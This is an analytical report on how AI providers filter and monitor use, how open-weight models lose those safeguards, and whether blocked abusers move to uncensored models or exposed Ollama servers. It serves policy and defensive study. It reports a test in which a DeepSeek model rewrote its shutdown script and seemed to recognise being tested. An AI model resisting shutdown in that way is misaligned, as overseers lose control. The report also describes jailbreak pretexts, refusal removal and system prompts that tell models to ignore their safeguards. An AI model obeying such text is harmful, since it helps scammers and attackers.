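# Missing prompt filters and usage monitoring in applications built on open-weight AI models, and whether malicious users move to laxer providers

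## How AI services filter and monitor use, and what it means for users to move

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and alter. A hosted model is one that people use over the internet while someone else runs it. Companies can host both open-weight models and closed models, whose weights stay private. Most of the capable open-weight models now come from China, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, according to Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

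Large AI companies screen requests, monitor account activity and ban people who abuse the service. Someone who downloads a model can run it without these safeguards. A lax provider is a service that lacks them or barely enforces them. It is unclear how much harm a well-guarded service prevents, because a person it turns away may give up the harmful purpose (deterrence) or pursue it with another provider, tool or method (displacement).

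### The path of a harmful request

Suppose someone asks a hosted chatbot to write an email that pretends to be from a bank and asks customers for their passwords. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes most of the safeguards the company would apply if the chatbot were Claude, and other large providers use broadly similar ones.

The service checks a user's account before any model runs, so it can turn away a fraudulent sign-up or a person it has already banned without knowing what they want to ask. But it can learn only a limited amount about a person from their account. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign national's access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched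 both models off for everyone.

The next step is the prompt filter, which is software outside the model that can block a request before the model answers. It is often a guard model, a separate AI model that classifies requests as harmful or harmless. Anthropic runs several guard models at once, each for a specific kind of harm, and also compares digital fingerprints of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. If a guard model detects a likely attempt to produce spam, for example, the system can add instructions that steer the answer instead of blocking the request. It stops the answer altogether only in a narrow set of cases.

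If the request for the bank email gets past the input filter, the model may still refuse to write it. This is a result of refusal training, which can cover requests outside the categories the filters look for. A user can get around this training with a jailbreak, a prompt or technique that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. For example, the user might say that the email is an exercise for bank staff. An output filter can still catch the email because it checks the model's answer, and a convincing phishing email looks the same whatever reason the user gave for wanting it.

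None of these layers connects one request with the next. Four hundred fake bank emails in an afternoon, for eleven different banks, could not be training material, though a single one could well be. To see the difference, a provider needs logs and someone to review them. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries to find conduct that looks abusive only in aggregate. It used this method to identify suspect users of a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, and staff reviewed those users before taking any action. Action can mean a warning, a suspension or a ban, and Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts in the second half of 2024.

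| Layer | Where it runs | What it catches that other layers miss | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | The provider's sign-up and login system | Known abusers and fraudulent sign-ups, whatever they ask | Gone; a local user needs no account |
| Prompt filter | The provider's servers, in front of the model | Recognisable abuse, including requests that would fool the model | Gone unless the new operator adds one |
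| Refusal training | Inside the weights | Harmful requests outside the filters' categories | Travels with the file, but fine-tuning can remove it |
| Output filter | The provider's servers, behind the model | Harmful answers to innocent-looking prompts | Gone unless the new operator adds one |
| Logging | The provider's storage, or sometimes the customer's | Nothing by itself; it keeps the record that review needs | The developer receives nothing; the new operator may keep a record or not |
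| Review | Automated summaries, then staff | Patterns across requests that look harmless one by one | Gone unless the new operator keeps logs and reads them |
| Ban | The provider's account system | Further use by someone the provider has already identified | No effect; the copy keeps working |

Refusal training is the only layer of protection built into the weights, and it can be undone by fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of new examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many users will lack the skill or incentive to do this, but that highly motivated malicious users remain a concern. Some developers also publish filter code alongside the weights, but it offers even less protection, since anyone with the technical background can write their own program to run the model without it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger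 and colleagues, 2023) judges that removing filters is easier than fine-tuning a model to be more dangerous, which takes a suitable dataset, computing power and expertise.

One response is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, so that people who remove its refusals find less to misuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this by filtering a model's pretraining data. OpenAI similarly filtered out hazardous biosecurity material when training its open-weight gpt-oss models. The approach suits dangers that depend on specialist knowledge, but it helps much less against fake bank emails, which require only fluent English and knowledge of what banks' emails look like.

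A developer that hosts its model can also withdraw it after release. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and announced the same day that it was removing access for all users. No developer can do this with a model that others have downloaded. OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that, after release, attackers could fine-tune the models for harm and OpenAI could not add protections or revoke access.

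The safeguards on downstream applications, which are products built on someone else's model, depend on how the application runs the model. If it calls a hosted model, the model developer's filters still apply, but the developer may see all of the application's users as one customer. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* therefore advises builders to store an identifier with each call and to consider assigning one to each user. If the application runs on downloaded weights, the model's developer can't catch what the builder misses.

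### Refusals, filters and monitoring are separate things

"Unfiltered" and "uncensored" can refer to a model without refusal training, a service without filters, or a service without monitoring, and any of these can occur without the others.

As released, OpenAI's gpt-oss models refuse harmful requests by default, but they come without filters or monitoring. OpenAI warned that developers and enterprises would in some contexts have to add their own safeguards to match the protections around its hosted models. It called the accompanying document a model card instead of a system card because other people would be building the systems. Conversely, a security firm could run an uncensored model, one whose refusal training has been deliberately removed, behind strict filters and log every request and who made it.

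Filtering can also happen without lasting records. Under zero data retention, which many regulated businesses have wanted, the provider analyses prompts and responses and then discards them, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains. The filter still checks each request, but nobody can later look for the four hundred bank emails. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring organisations with zero data retention to accept 30 days of storage if they wanted its strongest models. In September it offered a compromise in which the logs sit in the customer's own cloud storage, alerts go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads them. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic's compromise should help a bank that wants to catch a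 rogue employee, but it seems less useful when the customer is the abuser.

Where users move depends partly on whether they want to avoid filters or monitoring. Someone tired of refusals wants a model that answers and may not care who keeps a log, while someone afraid of the police wants a service that keeps no records and may put up with a few refusals.

### NTIA's 2024 report and the test of marginal risk

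In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published a report that discussed the loss of control over released weights. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had commissioned the report, which covered "dual-use foundation models". These are roughly large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety.

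According to NTIA's *Background* chapter, the central problem is that developers who publish weights can no longer see what users do or withdraw their access. Removing a model from a repository such as Hugging Face does not delete the copies people have already downloaded, and the French company Mistral AI released one of its models over a peer-to-peer network that no single party controls. NTIA also pointed out that being able to run a model privately, which prevents monitoring, is valuable to honest users. For example, a hospital that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send patient data to anyone.

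The *Public Safety* chapter of NTIA's report found that closed models can be misused too. Users can jailbreak them with creative prompts, and some can fine-tune them through the provider's own interface. The fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread online in early 2024 came from a closed model. But a closed provider can moderate the data that reaches the model and mix safety examples into any fine-tuning, and neither measure works reliably once the weights are public. In June 2026, Anthropic took a similar view of its hosted models. It suspected that no provider could yet achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks, so it tried to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and relied on monitoring to shut down the ones that succeed.

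To decide whether open weights deserved special restrictions, NTIA assessed their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what closed models and existing tools already allow. To count, a risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed models of the same class, and greater with large models than with smaller ones or ordinary technology such as search engines. It also had to come from future releases, beyond any risk from weights already public.

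The results of the test varied by harm. For child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate imagery (sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent), NTIA's *Societal Risks and Well-Being* chapter found that open models did increase marginal risk, through the volume and speed of production. For disinformation the assessments were mixed, partly because some researchers think distribution, rather than the cost of writing, limits such campaigns. NTIA called the added risk for weapons and cyberattacks unclear. The imagery finding was the firmest of these, but NTIA had extrapolated to larger models from image generators far too small to meet the report's own definition of the models it covered.

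Marginal risk is a sensible test, but it has two weaknesses. The first, which NTIA itself acknowledged, is that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify holding a model back may arrive only after its release. The second is that the baseline rises with every release. OpenAI asked whether publishing gpt-oss-120b would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It concluded that it would not, because on most tests existing open models came close to a version that OpenAI had deliberately fine-tuned for harm. Each developer in a long series of releases could truthfully say the same, even if the releases together advanced capabilities a great deal. NTIA had cautioned that its test did not make it wise to distribute an unsafe model just because equally unsafe ones exist.

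The report, now out of date, concluded that no model available at the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. Two years later, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in cyber capability by only four to seven months, a figure Hedlin cites.

NTIA recommended that the government not restrict open weights for now. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* chapter says the government should instead collect and evaluate evidence, act on it, and keep the option of restricting some classes of model later. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) described the proposed federal programme, which included indicators meant as warning signs.

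The advice against restriction remained influential after the administration that had requested it left office. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and a further order (text reproduced by CustomsMobile) told officials to review everything done under the revoked order. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan endorsed open models and, according to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*, assigned NTIA to convene meetings to promote their use among small and medium-sized businesses. US policymakers considered restrictions again in July 2026. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) reports that they weighed a ban on Chinese models and that 25 companies signed a letter defending open weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that by September, policymakers had debated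 a ban on open weights and decided against it.

The government has made less progress in gathering evidence. An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary testing, in which developers give the government early access to frontier models for cybersecurity evaluation. Officials at first planned to exempt open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). About a week later they were preparing to include the most capable open models, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Testing before release measures what a model can do but cannot show what people later do with it, which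 was a large part of what NTIA wanted the government to learn.

### What a blocked user can do

Marginal risk is the risk a new model adds beyond what the alternatives already allow. The same comparison applies to safeguards, because blocked users may move to another provider, which is called displacement. How much risk a safeguard removes therefore depends on which of four things a blocked user does.

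- **Giving up.** The user drops the harmful purpose. Someone who stops using AI and writes the bank emails by hand has not given up in this sense, only changed method.
- **Getting round the block.** The user stays on the service and rewords the request or finds a jailbreak.
- **Returning under a new account.** The user comes back after a ban, with a different email address or payment card.
- **Moving elsewhere.** The user goes to another provider, a downloaded model or a tool that does not involve AI.

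Which of these is easiest depends partly on which layer did the blocking. A refusal takes up a few seconds and leaves the account intact, so rewording the prompt is the obvious next step. After a ban, rewording is no longer possible, and the user has to choose between a new account and another provider. Moving to a downloaded model requires some hardware, though not always much. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on machines with 16 gigabytes of memory. Users don't need even that if a lax provider hosts the model for them.

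### Counting the harm averted

A short formula keeps these possibilities apart:

harm averted = N × b × (1 − m × s)

Here N is the number of harmful attempts, b is the share that the safeguard blocks, m is the share of blocked attempts that move elsewhere, and s is the harm of a moved attempt relative to an unblocked one. The result is in units of one unblocked attempt's harm. Attempts that eventually succeed on the same service, through a jailbreak or a new account, are best treated as never blocked, so they lower b.

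The formula above is the harm without the safeguard minus the harm with it. Without the safeguard, the harm is N. With it, N × (1 − b) attempts go through as before, and N × b × m attempts move and do s units of harm each.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 1,000 harmful attempts (N), each of which would do one unit of harm, and the safeguard blocks 80 percent of them (b = 0.8). Half of the blocked attempts move to another service (m = 0.5), where each does 60 percent of the harm it would have done on the original (s = 0.6). The harm averted is then 1,000 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 560 units. As a check, the 200 unblocked attempts do 200 units of harm and the 400 that move do 240, so 440 of the original 1,000 units remain.

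The safeguard averts nothing only if every blocked attempt moves and does just as much harm elsewhere (m = s = 1). People who call filters pointless because open models exist are assuming both conditions. If everyone moves but s stays at 0.6, the safeguard still averts 320.

The result can also be negative, meaning the safeguard has done more harm than good. A user who leaves a filtered service for an uncensored model may get fuller answers, with no limit on volume, which would raise s above 1. With m = 0.9 and s = 1.5, the formula gives −280. The result is negative only when m × s exceeds 1. If s is only slightly above 1, nearly all blocked attempts would have to move. If half of them move, each would have to do more than twice the original harm.

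The values of m and s probably vary with the kind of misuse. A user whose task needs the most capable model would fall some months behind by moving to an open one, about four by Mozilla's estimate. A user who wants a phishing email would lose almost no quality, because older models write those well. Averages can also mislead. If the people who move are the most determined and dangerous, m may be low while s is high, and a safeguard that stops many idle attempts may do little to stop the few most dangerous ones.

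The formula omits the information a provider loses when abusers leave. While they stay, the provider can log their requests. Anthropic compares signs of abuse with typical account activity, checks them against outside threat data and publishes some of what it learns. It also sent 421 pieces of content to the US clearing house for child exploitation reports in the second half of 2024. Once a person moves to a downloaded model, the provider can no longer monitor or report their requests. Part of this loss could go into s, because an attempt that nobody observes will probably get further before anyone stops it. But patterns in one abuser's requests also help a provider catch others, and the formula has no term for that.

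m is also hard to measure because a provider can't see what users do after they leave. Users who reword a request or open a new account leave traces that the provider can find, but those who give up and those who move both stop appearing. A fall in abuse after a new filter could therefore equally reflect deterrence or displacement. Estimates of m have to come from sources where people who leave may still be visible, such as download counts, visits to rival services, forum posts and reports from victims.

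## What is missing when open-weight models are hosted

People can use DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in four main ways: through DeepSeek's own app, through an application that runs on a large cloud platform, through a smaller company that specialises in running other developers' models, or by running the downloaded weights on a private server. In each case, the model keeps its refusal training unless someone has removed it. Filters, usage records and user bans depend on who runs the server.

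### DeepSeek's own app

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that the model on DeepSeek's website runs behind filters on the company's servers. According to the privacy policy quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek also estimates a user's location from their IP address, partly to detect unusual logins, and collects payment data from paying users. So DeepSeek can close a user's account, and it has some information that could help it recognise a banned user who comes back.

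Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) measures how much DeepSeek's filters achieve by comparing the August version of V4 Pro with and without them. Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but Concordia designed and ran the tests, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome.

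Test attackers who adapted their jailbreaks as they went lowered the unfiltered model's safety scores by about 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the kind of risk, according to 范 (2026), in *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本*. Turning on the filters raised resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain for biological risks. If all these points are on one scale, the attacks still lowered the filtered model's score by more than 20 points in at least one area. The filters on DeepSeek's servers therefore seem to help a good deal without stopping a persistent attacker.

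News reports gave more attention to tests of whether V4 Pro would resist being switched off, in which it rewrote its shutdown script in 40 percent of cases without filters and 12 percent with them. These tests measure the model's own behaviour, so they reveal little about misuse by people. Concordia also urged caution about the result because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested.

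A week after the assessment, on 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approval for its online service and its downloadable weights, which it treats as separate products. Before it releases any weights, it will remove the outside filters and test the model again. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, assigned separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If a model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model in an area, DeepSeek can release it under standard procedures. If it matches or beats that model, it needs further analysis, mitigation and approval from an ethics committee. If it reaches the level of the best closed models, DeepSeek can publish the weights only with documented evidence of a safety margin below its red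 lines.

Testing without filters is a sensible change because many people will run the model that way. But the lowest tier's baseline rises with every new release, a weakness it shares with NTIA's marginal-risk test.

### The large cloud platforms

According to Microsoft's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* page, the company hosts and sells V4 Pro through Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. By default, Microsoft filters all models on the platform except audio models for hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, protected material and attempts to hijack the model through its prompt. Microsoft's *DeepSeek V3.2* page, which covers an earlier DeepSeek model, says the filters check both prompts and answers. A builder who keeps Foundry's default settings therefore gets prompt and output filters that a downloaded copy would lack.

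The builder can also change these settings for each deployment. When Microsoft added an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 model, it advertised built-in content filtering "by default, with opt-out options for flexibility".

Even at full strength, default filters cover only some harms, and they make little difference to a fraudster if none of them detects fraud. The fake bank email from the previous section, for example, would probably pass because it is polite and contains no hate, sex or violence.

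Hosted copies can also be out of date. Microsoft's page for V4 Pro lists a version dated 23 April 2026, while the version Concordia tested dates from August and was markedly safer than its predecessor. When DeepSeek replaces the model in its app, every user gets the new one, but elsewhere a safety improvement takes effect only if the host or builder chooses to install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of Concordia and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, lists this problem among the risks of open release.

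Amazon's cloud division, AWS, leaves more to the customer. Its managed service, Bedrock, offered DeepSeek V3.2 but not V4 on 12 August 2026, according to *Open-Weight Frontier Models on AWS* (2026). Customers who wanted V4 had to load the weights onto rented AWS machines. For the DeepSeek models on Bedrock, AWS tells customers they "can implement safeguards" with a product called Guardrails, so content filtering depends on the customer setting it up.

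Guardrails can block chosen topics, words and personal information, according to HKU SPACE's *Protect your DeepSeek model deployments with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a copy of an AWS article. In principle this suits the bank email better than Microsoft's defaults, because a builder could make impersonating banks a forbidden topic, but the builder would have to anticipate that misuse.

AWS may run automated checks for breaches of its own rules or the model developer's, and in limited circumstances it may store or review inputs and outputs, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* terms. The same terms make customers responsible for what their users submit and generate. AWS can therefore act against a customer whose application is used for fraud, but finding the user responsible is mostly the customer's job.

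Developers also publish guard models that anyone can run beside an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The OpenAI model checks text against rules that the application's builder writes. In December 2025, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (2025) listed the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard among ordinary models. Choosing a DeepSeek model from that catalogue doesn't attach the guard model to it. The builder has to send each prompt or answer to the guard model separately and write the code that acts on the result.

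### Specialist hosts and private servers

Under the licence that DeepSeek uses for most of its weights, any company may host V4 Pro without asking permission and with whatever filters it likes. Many companies specialise in hosting open-weight models and compete on speed and price. A host that competes on price has some reason to skip a guard model, which uses computing power on every request and brings in no revenue.

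Builders may not notice when they have moved to such a host, because models in the same catalogue can have different rules about who keeps the data. Microsoft's catalogue also includes Kimi K3, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI and run by an outside company, Fireworks. Under the terms on Microsoft's *FW-Kimi-K3* page, customer data will leave Microsoft's systems, and different compliance and data-handling rules will apply.

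The private server is the only option that doesn't require an outside company, but V4 Pro, with about 1.6 trillion parameters, is too large for most people's hardware. Even the smaller V4-Flash takes up about 160 gigabytes, ten times the memory of a machine that can run the smaller gpt-oss model. A business can rent or buy enough hardware, but someone at home will usually run a much smaller model.

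Many people do this with Ollama, a free program that downloads and runs open-weight models. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the same computer, according to KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026), but it requires no login. This is reasonable on a laptop, but if the owner makes the server reachable from the internet, anyone who finds it can use its models, copy them or add new ones.

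The routes differ in who sets the filters and who can cut off an abuser:

| Route | Filters if nobody changes anything | What the builder or user can change | Who could cut off an abuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app | DeepSeek's own filters | Nothing on DeepSeek's servers | DeepSeek |
| Microsoft Foundry | Filters on prompts and answers, for set categories | The filters on each deployment | Microsoft can drop the builder; the builder can ban a user |
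| Amazon Bedrock (earlier DeepSeek models) | Possible automated abuse checks; content filters need setting up | Can add Guardrails or a guard model | AWS can drop the builder; the builder can ban a user |
| Specialist host | The host decides | Can add a guard model | The host can drop the builder; the builder can ban a user |
| Private server | None outside the model | Everything, including the refusal training | The server's owner, who may be the abuser |

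### Why builders leave filters out

Developers who download an open-weight model have to assemble protections that a hosted closed model often includes. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners in San Francisco in November 2024. It describes safety tools that duplicate one another, often don't work together and follow no common standard. These problems add development time and cost. New uses and new risks also appear faster than developers can update the tools.

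Filters are also expensive to run, and each one adds a delay. The hardware cost can be large relative to a small application. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model has about 20 billion parameters, which makes it larger than the models many people run themselves, which have 14 billion or fewer.

Wrongly blocked requests can be a stronger objection, because harmful requests are rare in most applications. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an application receives 100,000 requests a day and 100 of them are harmful. A filter that catches 90 percent of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless ones will stop 90 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, or about eleven harmless requests for every harmful one. Anthropic can reduce this problem by steering some answers instead of blocking them and by having staff review suspicious accounts. A three-person company is less able to do this,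 and it mostly hears from users whose harmless requests were blocked.

Some filters also conflict with privacy. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers to protect patient data would lose much of the benefit if it sent every prompt to an outside moderation service. It could run a guard model locally, but would have to pay for the extra hardware. Logging every prompt also creates a large store of sensitive data.

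Builders can unintentionally weaken the one protection they inherit, the model's refusals. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data had this effect. A company that trains its copy on years of customer-service conversations might end up with a model that answers customers better but is also more likely to write the bank email.

Builders pay for all of these measures, while the people who receive the fraudulent email are usually strangers to them. François and colleagues observe that where regulation is unsettled, developers often add safeguards because they fear for their reputation. A well-known brand therefore has more reason to be careful than an anonymous operator, who has much less to lose.

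Outsiders can't easily tell how many builders go without filters. Hosting companies know which customers have changed their default settings, but download counts don't show what safeguards people add to a model. Public code would give a partial answer because it shows calls to guard models, but companies usually keep the code for commercial applications private.

### What licences and the law require

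DeepSeek releases its open weights mainly under the MIT licence, a standard permissive software licence. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, this licence lets people use, change, share and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright and permission notice. It therefore doesn't require hosts or developers to filter prompts, log usage or ban users. ConductAtlas also lists a second DeepSeek licence that forbids certain uses.

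Other developers attach conditions to their licences, but these aren't always about safety. Moonshot modified the MIT licence for its Kimi K2 model in July 2025. According to Willison (2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), the change required products with more than 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. This condition protects Moonshot's credit for the model. Even a licence that banned fraud would give the developer grounds to sue but little chance of learning about the fraud.

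The EU AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on developers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the Act presumes a model poses systemic risk, and adds obligations, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The threshold counts only training, regardless of how many people later use the model or for what. A company that only hosts someone else's weights has done no training, so the threshold gives it no duty to filter prompts or keep logs. The paper also cites legal research that finds the Act leaves responsibility for harm at the deployment stage largely unresolved.

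In the EU, organisations may need to run their own safety tests before they use downloaded weights in applications the AI Act classes as high-risk, according to ChinaTechNews. These duties depend on the application's purpose, so a chatbot that screens job applicants could face more of them than a general chatbot that strangers use to write scams.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, report that the US Department of Homeland Security issued an order in October restricting DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. The order may keep the models out of government offices, but it doesn't set filtering requirements for private companies that host them.

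Ansari's paper also helps explain why a legal duty to filter would have limited effect. It examines twenty ways to govern models while they are in use, fifteen of which already have some commercial technology behind them. The twenty methods work best when the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. A legal duty could push careless builders to switch filters on, but an abuser who runs their own server would ignore it.

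### The SentinelLABS and Censys scan

Some private servers are open to everyone, usually because their owners changed a single setting. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet, spent 293 days looking for Ollama servers that strangers could reach. They published the results in January 2026 as SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, which reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different servers in 130 countries.

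Far fewer than 175,108 hosts were available at any one time. The researchers saw 36 percent of them only once. About 23,000 hosts (13 percent) each appeared in more than 100 observations, and together they produced about three quarters of all the data. Someone who wanted dependable free computing would have to rely on this smaller group. Within it, the researchers identified 5,000 capable hosts that were online 87 percent of the time on average.

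It is often unclear who owns the machines. By one classification, 56 percent were on fixed telecom networks, a category that includes home internet connections, and nearly a fifth fitted no category. A cloud company can switch off a misused server in its data centre, but a security team that notices misuse of a server in someone's home may have no legal right to act and no easy way to find the owner.

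Most of these machines run modest models. The three most common families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, all well behind the frontier, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters. The hosts also mostly used compressed versions that fit on ordinary hardware. This would lower s, the relative harm of a moved attempt in the previous section's formula, for tasks that need a strong model, but would barely lower it for scam emails.

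About 48 percent of hosts advertised tool use, meaning the model supports calling other software, for example to search files or run code. SentinelLABS rates this as the most serious risk because an outsider might get such a model to act on its owner's systems as well as produce text. The figure is best read as an upper limit on the hosts where this could happen, because Ollama lists tool support even if nobody has connected the model to other software.

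The researchers also found at least 201 hosts, about one in 870, whose system prompts contained standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. A system prompt is text that an operator places before every conversation to set the model's behaviour. The true number must be higher, because the scan could read only the system prompts that servers revealed in their responses. The count also misses hosts where the operator removed safeguards by running an uncensored model without any such instruction.

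Reuters reported that, in the same research, about 7.5 percent of the system prompts the researchers could read might enable harmful activity. This broader measure is compatible with the count of 201, which covers only one recognisable kind of instruction but includes all hosts. The 7.5 percent is a share of the readable prompts alone and can't be assumed to hold for all 175,108 hosts, because operators who leave their prompts readable may differ from those who don't.

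The scan showed that these servers answered strangers and what their models could do, but it did not examine what people asked them. Many of the servers probably belong to students, hobbyists and companies that made a mistake. An owner may even have put a good filter in an application that uses the model, without realising that an outsider can bypass the application and send requests directly to Ollama.

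### Evidence that outsiders use exposed servers

Later scans come closer to showing that outsiders use exposed servers. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, September 2026) reported that Mysterium VPN, a privacy software company, had found 36,769 exposed AI services, only 2 percent of which required a login at the web level. On 10 November, the security company Rapid7 scanned for open Ollama servers and examined the list of models on each. According to KIberblick, 4,209 of the 7,675 servers, or 54.8 percent, showed signs that outsiders had accessed them.

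The totals don't show that exposure fell during 2026. The January study counted every host observed over 293 days, Rapid7 reported a single scan, and Mysterium VPN counted other software as well as Ollama.

Rapid7's evidence was mostly traces left by visitors. On 3,091 servers, the model list contained names that looked like markers, some of which included the server's own IP address. On 1,817, someone had loaded a model from a bare IP address instead of a normal website. Someone other than the owner probably made these changes, but the traces don't show why, and many may come from automated programs that catalogue open servers. Rapid7's method would also miss a visitor who only sent prompts, for example to write scam emails, because prompts add nothing to the model list.

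In June 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig documented an attacker who found an Ollama server with no login, checked that it would answer and then connected a hacking tool to it, all without needing to exploit a software flaw. In October, Markovic (2026) reported in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* that attackers had built an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency.

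These cases show that criminals use open servers, but there are too few reports to estimate how often. They also don't show that attackers moved there from guarded services, because nothing in them indicates that the attackers had first tried one and been refused. Sysdig says exposed servers appeal to attackers because they have no usage limits, cost the attacker nothing and don't tie requests to a customer. Attackers might prefer them for those reasons even if hosted models never refused a request.

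For someone banned elsewhere, though, an exposed server removes one of the main obstacles to using an open-weight model. They don't need a powerful computer or an account, and the server's owner pays for the electricity.

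## Language models stripped of refusals and the applications built on them

Most models on exposed servers come from ordinary model families, and many probably still refuse harmful requests. People who want a language model without refusals can download one of the thousands of versions that others have already altered and published. Developers have built chatbots, hacking tools and other applications on these uncensored models.

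### How many there are

The most detailed count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which the AI security company published in September. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific publishers had uploaded. The search covered January 2024 to early March 2026 and returned 17,727 candidates, which an AI model, GPT-5, then sorted:

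| Type | Repositories | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Original uncensored model | 3,471 | A model whose refusals someone deliberately removed or weakened |
| Compressed copy | 8,164 | A repackaged uncensored model, usually made smaller to run on ordinary computers |
| Merge | 547 | A blend of an uncensored model with other models |
| Dataset | 178 | Training examples that GPT-5 classed as malicious |
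| False match | 5,367 | A search result that did not belong in the study |

10a Labs did not check GPT-5's labels against human judgement, so the error rate is unknown. The search would miss an uncensored model whose uploader avoided the usual words, and it left out other repositories, including the main Chinese ones. Other counts differ because they use different definitions of these models. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024.

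At least 1,055 accounts had published an original uncensored model by March 2026, and 61 percent of them had published only one. Until November 2025, the number of original uncensored models grew by about 89 a month. Then a program that automates the removal of refusals became popular, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. Lack of skill, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* expected to hold many users back, is now a much smaller obstacle, and someone who downloads a finished uncensored model needs hardly any skill.

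The supply doesn't depend on any one country's developers either. The share of new uncensored repositories built on Chinese models rose from 1 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed near half. 10a Labs attributes this mostly to the wide use of Alibaba's Qwen models, not to a preference for Chinese ones.

### Whether the altered models comply

A model can have "uncensored" in its name and still refuse some requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested 20 uncensored models and five unmodified ones on 50 harmful requests. Nearly all the requests were written without jailbreaks, because a model with no refusals should comply without them. GPT-5 graded the answers, and its judgement of whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's own in 99.7 percent of a sample of 300.

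The uncensored models complied with 80.0 percent of the requests on average, compared with 19.2 percent for the unmodified ones. In Sokhansanj's preprint, posted a month earlier, the figures were 74.1 and 18.8 percent, and 10a Labs quotes the 74.1. For the group of requests that included phishing scripts, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75 percent. Model size made little difference, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models five times larger.

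A model complied in this test if it gave at least part of what the request asked for. Sokhansanj did not test whether the answers would work in practice, which matters far more for malware than for a fake bank email. The 20 models were not a random sample, because Sokhansanj favoured large, recent models from each family that could still run on good home hardware. The average across everything on Hugging Face could therefore be quite different.

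The result still fits the expectation in the first section that s (the relative harm of a moved attempt) is close to 1 for tasks that need only fluent text.

### Why copies outlast the original

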